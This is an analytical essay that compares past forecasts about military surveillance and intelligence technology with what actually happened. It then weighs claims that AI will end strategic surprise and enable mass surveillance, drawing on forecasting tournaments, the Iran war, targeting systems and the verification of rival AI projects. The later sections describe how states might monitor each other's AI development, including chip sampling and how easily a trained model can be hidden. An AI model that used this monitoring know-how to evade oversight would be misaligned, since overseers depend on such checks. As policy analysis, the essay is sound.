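The table compares what forecasters promised with what happened in each of the eight cases. "Late" means a forecast came true well after its date, or well after its supporters expected. A dash means that nobody made a clear forecast of that kind, or that events have not tested it.

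| Case | Technology | Visibility | Intent | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American war plans, 1995–2009 | Partly true | Partly true | False | False | Partly true |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Late | Late | Partly true | Partly true | Partly true |
| Satellites and submarines | Late | Partly true | – | – | – |
| Total Information Awareness and phone records | Partly true | Partly true | Partly true | – | Partly true |
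| Gaza | True | Partly true | False | – | False |
| China | True | True | – | False | Partly true |
| Google Flu Trends | True | Partly true | – | False | – |
| Crime, unrest and lives | True | – | – | Partly true | False |

Another scorer could reasonably change several of these marks. The outcome mark for China combines some success in deterring protest with the failed hope that the internet would bring down the Communist Party. The outcome mark for crime prediction rests mostly on Chicago, since the Los Angeles trial did not rule out a small benefit. The first two rows are related, because the war in Ukraine tested many of the same forecasts as the American wars.

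Forecasters were usually right that engineers would build the sensors and that the sensors would reveal much more than before. They were much less reliable about what people would learn from the data and what good it would do. Of the 15 marks for technology and visibility, 8 are true or late and none is false. Of the 15 marks for intent, prediction and outcome, none is true and 7 are false. Changing a few marks would not alter this pattern.

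The "partly true" marks cover some complete successes. American intelligence correctly judged that Russia would invade Ukraine, the National Security Agency (NSA) caught Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway, and EMBERS predicted Latin American protests days ahead. In all three cases, people had already put a plan into words, and someone else had access to those words or to reports of them. Forecasts of intent did worse when forecasters inferred a plan from movements, purchases or phone records.

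Predictions from data also worked better when forecasters could often check them against what happened. Flu forecasters learn every week how far off they were and can correct their models, while a government trying to predict civil wars may wait years for a new case.

### Seven causes of failure

Some things stay hidden because of physical barriers. Submarines are the best example, because seawater absorbs light and radio waves, and better detectors do not change this. O'Hanlon reported that the best infrared detectors had up to a hundred times as many pixels as twenty years earlier, but infrared light still could not travel far through water, soil or metal. This cause of failed forecasts is the easiest to foresee, because the physics is already known.

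Because terrorist attacks are rare, most of Total Information Awareness's alarms would probably have been false, and its designers had few real attacks to learn from or test it against.

Adaptation and deception are harder to plan for because the enemy chooses them in response to the sensor, as Serbian forces did with their decoys in Kosovo. The more an air force relies on a particular sensor, the more its enemy gains from fooling that sensor, so a system may perform better in tests than in a long war.

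The analysis bottleneck is the gap between how much data is collected and how much people can read and understand. In Xinjiang, it led overworked officials to feed unchecked answers back into the policing platform. Of the seven causes, this is the one AI can most obviously reduce.

Fixed beliefs did the most harm in Gaza, where Israeli officers had Hamas's plan of attack but were sure Hamas was deterred. Most of the evidence also fitted that belief, because an army that only wants to look ready for war trains much like one that intends to fight.

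Leaders can fail to act on a correct warning, as Russia's did before Ukraine invaded the Kursk region in 2024. They often hesitate because the warning might be wrong and acting on it has definite downsides.

The last cause is that both sides in a war can gain better surveillance, as in Ukraine. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that drones had given neither army a decisive edge, partly because each kept countering the other's innovations. Bolton and Nagl, in *Innovation and Adaptation*, describe 2024 as a year of inconclusive counterattacks and very small territorial gains, despite losses greater than any in Europe since the Second World War. The United States has also begun to lose its monopoly on such surveillance. Laird (2026), in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, summarises an interview in which O'Hanlon said that Russian surveillance had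 helped Iran make precise strikes on Gulf states.

These seven causes help explain the pattern in the table. A technology forecast comes true if the device works, so only physical barriers regularly make it fail. A visibility forecast can also fail because the people being watched adapt. An intent forecast can fail because nobody read the data or because officers were sure they already knew the answer. Any of the seven can make an outcome forecast fail. A forecaster with good reason to be confident that a new camera will work therefore has much less reason to be confident that it will bring victory.

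### Why forecasters were optimistic

The causes of failure were often known in advance. In 1995 Martin Libicki wrote about decoys, guerrillas and floods of data, yet official plans became more confident over the following years. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Herbert Lin, a Stanford University physicist who works on security and technology, offers psychological, cultural and organisational reasons for such confidence.

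The psychological reasons for these failures are familiar biases. People planning a new project imagine that it will go well and ignore how long similar projects took, an error called the planning fallacy. They also judge unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. Someone who wants a weapon to work will accept a good test result if it is plausible, but a bad one only if it is undeniable. A programme can therefore keep its supporters for years after passing a few early tests.

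American military culture adds to this optimism. Many officers learned that radar and the atomic bomb had won the Second World War, and the armed forces prize a "can-do" attitude that makes doubters look disloyal. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, argued that missile defence was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problem. RAND found a belief among Future Combat Systems managers that they should stay positive to motivate people instead of dwelling on problems.

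Organisations also reward optimism. A programme manager competes with others for money, and Congress or the Pentagon may cancel a programme whose manager speaks frankly about its faults. Some managers exaggerate on purpose, and others come to believe their own claims. Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell the two apart and that both have the same effect on the budget.

Lin also describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the enemy will not find an answer. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on each missile and expected its lead to last a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same, with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Admiral Owens made a subtler version of this mistake in 1995 when he assumed that American forces would always adapt faster than their enemies.

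Bias and self-interest explain the forecasts about weapons better than those about sensors. Lin's main examples are failures such as the US Navy's rail gun, an electromagnetic cannon that cost about $500 million over fifteen years before the navy cancelled it in 2021. Direct-fire weapons were also the worst category in Kott and Perconti's review. But forecasts about sensors were nearly all correct, even though sensor programmes had similar managers and budgets, so bias and self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. They also do little to explain the forecasts of outsiders such as David Brin and John Perry Barlow, who had no programme to protect.

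Lin thinks people are too optimistic about technology in the near term and too pessimistic about it in the long term, a pattern known as Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara. Early forecasts concentrate on the obvious uses of an invention, and many of these run into practical obstacles. Later, engineers solve the problems and people find uses that nobody had imagined. Armies never had much use for electricity as a way of electrocuting enemies, but it gave them radio, radar and computers. The satellite navigation system GPS developed in the same way. In 1977 government auditors complained that its future users had not formally established a need for it. Its portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the Gulf War, but today almost every American military vehicle and aircraft depends on it.

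The law is a useful warning, but it doesn't say when the short run ends, so almost any invention's history can be made to fit it. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) argues that forecasters could time their predictions better by measuring long trends. For weapons from longbows to tanks, Kott calculated how much energy per second each could direct at its target per kilogram of the whole system. The figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Trends like this can help to date a technology forecast, but it is harder to find a measure that would show a similar trend in how well commanders know their enemies' plans.

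### Whether the cases were chosen for failing

The choice of cases explains some of the difference between the two groups, since Gaza and Google Flu Trends are famous because they went wrong. Without those two rows, the difference is smaller but remains. Of the remaining marks, 4 of the 12 for intent, prediction and outcome are false and none is true, while none of the 11 for technology and visibility is false.

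Secrecy probably makes forecasts that information technology would reveal intentions look less accurate than they were. An intelligence agency that learns an enemy's plans usually keeps quiet about it, whereas a surprise attack becomes public at once.

Open Philanthropy describes a similar problem in the wider debate about long-range forecasting, where each side lists a few forecasts that seem to support its view. Kott and Perconti's larger collection of forecasts reduces this problem but covers only technology. Connable (2026) judges in *Betting on blue* that forecasters have inadequate evidence about land warfare as a whole. So nobody can yet say what share of forecasts about intent or outcomes come true.

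Research on political forecasts offers a partial substitute. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where experts had no advantage even at shorter range. A government could use this finding to test a forecasting system quickly. If the system cannot beat a simple rule at predicting unrest next month, the government has little reason to trust its five-year forecast.

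### Whether late forecasts are failures

Whether a forecast that came true late counts as a failure depends on who relied on its date. Kott calls Future Combat Systems visionary but far ahead of its time, and argues that the army should have known in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. A forecast that came true in 2023 was wrong for a general deciding in 1999 how much armour a vehicle needed, but right and valuable for a research manager choosing which sensors to study.

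By the standard Fye and colleagues used, Libicki's 1995 forecast for 2008 would count as correct if it came true by about 2012. Small drones began monitoring most of the Ukrainian front more than ten years after that.

What arrived also differed from what the forecasters had described. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* identifies cheap, agile reconnaissance drones as the most marked change in Ukraine. Both sides have them, largely because of their low price. The forecast that armies would see most vehicles near the front therefore came true late, and in Ukraine this has not given either side the lasting advantage that was predicted.

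Analysts disagree about whether this amounts to the revolution in military affairs that forecasters promised in the 1990s. CNAS said in early 2024 that it did not, because most drones still needed human pilots, worked only over short distances and were not broadly networked. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the new methods of fighting in Ukraine, taken together, do meet the definition. Some of the disagreement arises because drones became far more numerous and flew much further in the two years between these assessments. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* applies a stricter standard, arguing that a true revolution must produce victories, and neither side has broken through.

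O'Hanlon's present view falls between these. Laird reports that O'Hanlon thinks drones have revolutionised close combat in Ukraine, but largely because the front hardly moves and both armies have had years to fill it with drones. If he is right, the forecast of a transparent battlefield has come true for one kind of war, and an army that attacks quickly in an unexpected place may still find gaps in drone coverage. A war in Korea, where the border is short and heavily fortified, would probably resemble the war in Ukraine more than a war in the Baltic states would.

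### Forecasts that expected too little

Forecasters have been too cautious often enough that always betting against the enthusiasts would be a mistake. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, said that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1957. O'Hanlon forecast, in Kott and Perconti's rewording, that networks would lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield. Ukrainian command posts now routinely watch live drone video.

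A more recent example is O'Hanlon's 2018 review, which attributed the difficulty of fighting insurgents partly to the lack of sensors that could reliably find enemy infantry at a distance. Within about five years, drone crews in Ukraine were hunting individual soldiers. The problem remains in crowded cities, but sensors improved faster than his review suggested.

Some of the largest underestimates concerned what governments could do. Barlow and President Clinton underestimated China's ability to control the internet. When the FBI warned of "going dark", it underestimated how much its investigators could still learn.

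Nearly all these mistakes were about what people could build, see or control. Sceptics such as Libicki and H. R. McMaster did better when they doubted that sensors would reveal an enemy's plans. The clearest exception is the American warning in February 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine.

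## Claims that AI will end surprise in intelligence and war

In the mid-1990s Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, predicted that armies would compete for "information superiority". Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, urge American officers to seek "analytic superiority" instead. They mean the ability to collect data, build models from it and use those models in operations, while stopping the enemy from doing the same. Other recent claims about AI in war and intelligence cover all five kinds of forecast:

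1. Technology. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, expects AI to take over much of the work of sorting data, noticing anomalies and proposing explanations. Some of this has already happened. In the army's XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people using AI did fire-support work that had needed far more people during the Iraq War.
2. Visibility. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, ask whether AI will uncover secrets by inferring them from information that nobody protects. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official whom they interviewed, fears that enemies will find American forces through "patterns in the way we do operations".
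3. Intent. Pruet and colleagues write that, "in an extreme limit", AI may roughly reconstruct what leaders said behind closed doors without any spying or leaks.
4. Prediction. They also write that over the previous year AI became about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events.
5. Outcome. Pfaff wants AI to give commanders "decision dominance over an adversary", mainly by helping them adapt faster than the enemy. Admiral Owens had the same hope in 1995.

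Most of these claims are more careful than those of the 1990s. Pruet and colleagues offer the idea about closed doors only as a possibility. None of their interviewees, who included H. R. McMaster, felt confident predicting how AI would change international security. They stated their claim about forecasting as fact, which was slightly premature in February 2026 because one of the two papers they cited for it, by Janna Lu, had found that language models still did significantly worse than experts. Later results have largely confirmed the claim.

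Pruet and colleagues also distinguish secrets about technology from secrets about people. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone published it. An AI that makes mathematical discoveries could find a secret like that without spying, because it follows from mathematics. By contrast, AI could estimate whether a cabinet will go to war from the ministers' past behaviour, but the ministers could still choose otherwise.

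### Removing the analysis bottleneck

Many earlier systems collected far more than people could read, and AI removes most of that limit. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the AI chips in the United States can produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. AI can read on a similar scale. If 5,000 Hamas fighters each spent 20 minutes a day on the phone, it would take around 280 linguists, each listening for six hours a day, to get through the roughly 1,700 hours of calls. AI could transcribe, translate and summarise all the calls overnight and compare them with every earlier report.

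AI could also search an army's own files. On the night before the attack of 7 October 2023, it could have shown General Halevi, within seconds, the Jericho Wall plan, which he had never heard of, and the analyst's warning about it.

Some older systems failed because they had too few people to read what they collected. Those failures are weak evidence that AI will fail too, but AI still cannot analyse calls that nobody intercepted.

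### What AI changes about the other causes of failure

| Cause of failure | Effect of more capable AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers | Mostly unchanged | Software cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor, though AI may help to invent better sensors. |
| Rare events | Smaller problem | AI can investigate each alarm and dismiss more false ones, but there are few real attacks to learn from. |
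| Adaptation and deception | Unchanged or worse | Opponents can use AI to design and test their deceptions. |
| Fixed beliefs | Smaller problem | AI can argue against the accepted view every day at little cost, but leaders can ignore it. |
| Failure to act on warnings | Slightly smaller problem | Better probabilities help, but acting on a warning still has costs. |
| Both sides seeing more | Mostly unchanged | Rivals get similar AI unless one country keeps a large lead. |

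Pfaff explains why commanders will find it hard to know when to trust AI about an enemy's intent. A soldier can check the image when a model identifies a tank, but nobody can confirm in advance a model's conclusion that the enemy is preparing a feint. Even the outcome may not show whether the model was right, because a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. Grossman and Goldman note that language models became good at writing computer code partly because there was plenty of code to learn from and the answers were easy to check, while good data about war is scarce.

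AI may also create new surprises. Pruet and colleagues describe military plans that contain traps, which are moves that look attractive to anyone who doesn't look far enough ahead. If American AI could plan eight moves ahead and an enemy's AI only five, American planners could set a trap seven moves deep that the enemy would not see. A country might also make a military breakthrough inside a data centre, where satellites would detect almost nothing of the work.

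### AI against expert forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular tournaments between professional forecasters and bots, programs that use language models to research and answer questions. Typical questions in its spring 2026 tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of the ten best bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

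100 × ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂)

where *p*₁ is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and *p*₂ is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
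| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the correct answer about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about a quarter of one percent less. If the teams were equally skilled, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than 90 percent of the time.

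The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus put the 95 percent margin of error at about 3.6 points. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The best individual people still have a small lead. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

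Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected human forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, from people who worked largely alone. The criticism is fair, but Metaculus used new forecasts from a team of people and also found AI and humans nearly equal in accuracy.

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, because an older model's forecasts had almost exactly matched the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the market price available to them, but neither had the superforecasters. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) found that four leading models also failed to beat the betting market over the tournament's 104 matches. Guo measured accuracy with the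 Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes.

The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best teams of people at short-range questions with clear answers. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, but he changed his mind within a year. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that AI held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

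### Why a good average need not mean a warning

Experts have often failed to foresee attacks, so an AI that matched them would not by itself end surprise. Average accuracy scores also reveal little about how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose an intelligence agency asks two forecasters, Anna and Ben, every night for 1,000 nights whether a neighbour will attack the next day. One attack comes. Anna says 0.1 percent every night, and Ben does too, except on the night before the attack, when he says 30 percent. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 1, their average scores would differ by only about 0.0005, even though only Ben gave a warning.

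Under the Metaculus scoring rule, Ben beats Anna that night by 100 × ln(0.30 / 0.001), or about 570 points. Averaged over 1,000 nights, his lead is 0.57 points per question, far less than the margin of error in the spring tournament. If Ben had also said 30 percent before ten quiet days, his lead would shrink to about 0.21 points. Most governments would still much prefer Ben, but a 99-question tournament could not reliably show that he was better.

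AI may still be good at forecasting rare events. It can answer the same question every night for every border in the world at little expense, building a record much faster than human experts could. But someone has to design it to forecast rare events. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That instruction usually improves an average score, but it could delay a warning of something unprecedented. None of those bots finished in the top ten in the spring, and the best systems may handle unprecedented events differently.

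Human and AI forecasters can also make the same mistake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. This miss proves little on its own, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says such forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

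A government considering an attack also needs conditional forecasts, such as what the enemy will do if bombing begins. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year before Alexander wrote. Experts he spoke to expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions.

### Language models and the start of the war with Iran

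The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after the leading language models of the time had finished training. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used this timing in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* to test how models reason about a war without knowing how it turns out. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models news articles published before each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers.

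On the eve of the attack, all three models identified the danger from the same articles but interpreted American intentions differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed the deployment as so large that President Trump could not easily withdraw it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in talks and rated it more likely that Washington would prefer sanctions and diplomacy.

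Several models also avoided relying too much on the most recent precedent, Iran's weak retaliation in June 2025. They predicted that Iran's leaders would react differently now that they had survived one attack. The models were less reliable about politics. Gemini, for example, overestimated the chance that Britain would join the attack, partly because the opposition politician Nigel Farage was demanding it.

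Li and colleagues present their work mainly as a study of reasoning rather than a test of accuracy, and it has two weaknesses as evidence about surprise. First, people wrote the questions, so a model asked whether Iran could disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz did not have to think of that danger itself. Many surprises come from questions nobody asked. Second, some later news may have reached the models. One answer for 28 February refers to the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March.

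### Joel Brenner's case that surprise will persist

Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2026) that AI will not eliminate strategic surprise. He accepts that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but he expects it to lack important data, opponents to deceive it, and leaders to misread or politicise its results. He makes the argument more briefly in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

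His point about missing data is sound. AI cannot read an order that a leader gave face to face and nobody recorded, and both Ukraine in 2024 and Hamas in 2023 kept their plans within small groups until late. AI can narrow the gap by drawing inferences from other evidence and helping agencies decide where to look next. But it also makes convincing false messages easy to produce, so an agency that collects more may also collect more of them.

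Brenner is also right that governments, unlike the weather, react to one another's moves. An attacker could ask widely available models which plan looks least likely and then choose it. A general with two equally good dates for an attack could even toss a coin. Before the toss, no intelligence of any kind could predict the date with better than 50 percent accuracy. Afterwards, AI could search for signs of the decision. AI may therefore do more to reveal plans that people have already made than to predict their choices.

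His claims about how AI reasons are weaker. He argues that a system trained only on past events will tend to miss unprecedented ones, as CIA analysts did in 1962. They concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba, since it had never done such a thing before. The United States had suspended spy flights over the island, but the CIA's director, John McCone, suspected the truth before there were photographs, because he wondered what the new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles there were meant to protect. McCone too had only past events to learn from. AI now proves theorems that nobody had proved before, so training on existing work does not limit it to repeating that work. A proof is easier to check than a forecast, but the models' answers about Iran also departed from precedent.

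Brenner also writes that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". The Metaculus results count against this, at least for events a few months away. Metaculus chose its ten best bots in the spring by their results on one set of questions, and those bots also did clearly better than the whole field on another set. Their skill would not have carried over if probabilities for such events were meaningless. Brenner's claim is stronger for distant events, because small differences have more time to grow.

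He expects competing AI systems to disagree, and says a government would be more likely to be surprised if they agreed. The models in Guo's World Cup test picked the same result as most likely in 92 percent of matches. Football matches usually have obvious favourites, so models may disagree more about wars. But similar models could make the same mistake in several agencies at once, and officials might take their agreement for independent confirmation.

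Finally, Brenner argues that even a humanlike AI would have a point of view and could therefore be surprised. This is true, and it shows that surprise will not disappear, but it leaves open whether AI could make surprise much rarer.

### AI-assisted targeting and the Strait of Hormuz

American forces reportedly used language models in the Iran war to process satellite images, assess intercepted signals and simulate battles. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, argues that this shortened the time from detection to strike and left people less time to question the results. In Israel's earlier war in Gaza, an Israeli system called Gospel recommended 200 targets in less than two weeks, at least 100 times the rate of human officers, who might have produced 50 in a year.

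AI removed the bottleneck in finding targets, so the limit became the time people spent checking them. Lavender, an Israeli system, scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men as possible militants, and analysts reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour day. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, although the army disputed the magazine's account. Csernatoni wants armies to keep some targeting decisions slow enough for a person to overrule the software.

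The United States and Israel were very good at finding and hitting fixed sites in Iran, but less successful at forecasting what Iran would do. According to Brenner, Trump was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, but a successor took over within days, and Iran attacked tankers and effectively closed the strait.

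The models that Li and colleagues tested gave reasons why this could happen. Qwen 3.5, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, answered that a government fighting for survival would use the strait as a weapon even if doing so hurt its own exports. Claude answered that Iran did not need to sink every ship, because insurers were refusing to cover voyages through the Gulf. The models gave these answers after the fighting had begun and tankers had been attacked, so the answers do not show that the models would have warned Trump in time. The models also predicted that an untested new leader would escalate to look strong, which cast doubt on a quick collapse.

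For decades, Iran had threatened to close the strait, so American planners did not need AI to think of the danger. Trump misjudged how long Iran's government would last, and he was so certain that a contrary forecast might not have changed his mind. The American military has not published its models' predictions about the strait, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models failed to predict the danger or leaders ignored the predictions.

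## Claims that AI will see everything as an overseer

People now forecast that AI will let overseers see everything, whether they oversee citizens, rival states, software or AI systems themselves. Overseers should find this easier than intelligence agencies, which mostly watch people who have no duty to answer them. An overseer has authority as well as sensors. For example, a government can fine its citizens, treaty inspectors can demand entry to a building, and an AI company can record every action its model takes.

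### A list of everyone who disagrees

In January 2026, Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. With enough recording devices, it could do the same for in-person conversations. A government might then list everyone who disagrees with it, "even if such disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do".

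Amodei was writing about AI more capable than any that existed at the time. He thought it might arrive within one or two years or take much longer, and he wrote that he did not mean to communicate certainty or even likelihood. He argued from what such AI could do and from China's existing use of AI surveillance.

The visibility part of his warning is plausible. He thought the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could sort through the recordings. If 340 million Americans each speak 16,000 words a day, they produce about 5.4 trillion words a day. At ten cents per million words, reading them all would cost about $540,000 a day, or roughly $200 million a year, excluding microphones and transcription. A large intelligence agency could afford that. Encryption would protect private messages only until someone broke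 into the phones that display them.

His claim about hidden disagreement is an intent forecast, but the base rate is more favourable than it was for Total Information Awareness, because dissenters are much more common than terrorists. Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 adults oppose the government, and software that lists opponents judges each adult correctly 80 percent of the time. The list will contain 240 opponents and 140 supporters, so 63 percent of the names will be right. Picking out the opponents who will organise a protest is much harder, because there are few of them.

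The software would also have to learn to recognize hidden disagreement from examples of people whose real opinions are known. Few people reveal their real opinions in a country where they are afraid to. In China, for example, people overstate their support for the Communist Party when researchers ask them directly. AI trained on what people say openly could copy that error, although private messages would help correct it.

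### How inaccurate surveillance does harm

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney forecast that AI will soon notice offences such as littering and jaywalking, add them to the offender's official record and issue a fine at once. They expect the worst damage to come from "chilling effects", in which people censor themselves and conform because someone may be watching, and worry less about whether AI will judge people correctly. They say surveillance chills people more when it is personal, its rules are uncertain and an authority backs it.

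Suppose a student is deciding whether to attend a meeting about police violence. She does not know what the software flags, but she thinks there is a small chance that attending will cost her a job, so she stays home. Her decision depends on what she believes about the system, not on its true error rate. A less accurate system might frighten her more, because behaving innocently would offer less protection.

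Penney had found evidence of such an effect in a 2016 study of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Views of the articles fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance in June 2013. Other news may explain part of the fall. But reading the articles was legal, and readers stayed away without the NSA having to identify them.

Inaccurate surveillance also harms the people it flags, as the detentions in Xinjiang showed. Amodei argues that autocracies have so far depended on human staff, who sometimes refuse cruel orders, and that AI would remove this limit. If he is right, AI could make repression worse without getting any better at predicting who is dangerous.

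Surveillance can do harm even when it is accurate. Schneier and Penney note that same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Public opinion changed partly because some people broke the rules and others saw that little harm followed. Software that caught every offender might have prevented that change.

Their essay is weaker on how large these effects will be. They write that AI surveillance has no real historical precursors, but Xinjiang's policing platform is a close one. They also describe a man whose face, name and identity number appeared on a Beijing billboard that called him untrustworthy. He had been blacklisted for not repaying his loans, so the case shows that cameras can be used to recognise and shame a known debtor, but not that they can be used to judge strangers.

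Some people who make the same forecast welcome it. Schneier and Penney quote Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, as saying that "citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting". Ordinary cameras have reduced crime only modestly, which suggests that he was too confident, although those cameras could not identify offenders or fine them immediately.

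A poor record of predicting what individuals will do is therefore no reason to feel safe from AI surveillance. Amodei wants to bar all democracies from mass surveillance of their own citizens, and would support new laws or even a constitutional amendment to do so. Schneier and Penney want bans on facial recognition and limits on how long companies and governments keep data. These rules would apply no matter how well the software worked.

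### What states can see of each other's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that countries could deter each other from racing to dominate the world with AI. A country that tried would face sabotage by its rivals, ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on its data centres. The paper called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Such deterrence can work only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and can tell it from an ordinary one.

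The largest data centres are hard to hide. If a building holds 100,000 AI chips and each uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, it draws 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. It needs power lines and a lot of cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power large data centres can use. Analysts can spot these buildings for much the same reasons they could spot the Chinese missile silos at Yumen.

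Chips are easier to hide than buildings. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could trace most of them from sales records. But a chip fits in a suitcase. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range that shows how little outsiders knew.

Where inspectors do have access, they need not examine every chip. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with what its developer had declared. If a developer secretly used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden model, the chance that a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them is

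1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

This works only for chips that the inspectors know about, and only if the developer cannot falsify the records.

Outsiders can learn much less about algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that one measure of OpenAI's progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. This calculation was possible only because OpenAI published the figures in November. Satellite images of its data centres could not have revealed the change.

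A trained model is also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up two terabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, which would be even easier to hide than Iran's missing uranium.

Satellites cannot show what a government intends to do with a data centre. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a military model, just as the same tanks can be used for an exercise or an invasion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected spies to supply some of the missing information. They also suggested that AI could inspect a rival's project and report whether it broke the rules without revealing its secrets. The AI could read far more code than human inspectors can, but each side would have to trust it and the computers it ran on.

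They are therefore right to assume that rivals can see each other's large data centres, but have weaker grounds for assuming that rivals can tell how close a project is to success. A country that misjudged this could overlook a real bid for dominance or bomb a data centre that was running chatbots, and either mistake could be disastrous.

### The dispute over perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman supported limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. AI companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men suggested perplexity as a shared measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

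Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers divide a text that the model has not seen into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average loss, or log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*pᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Lower is better.

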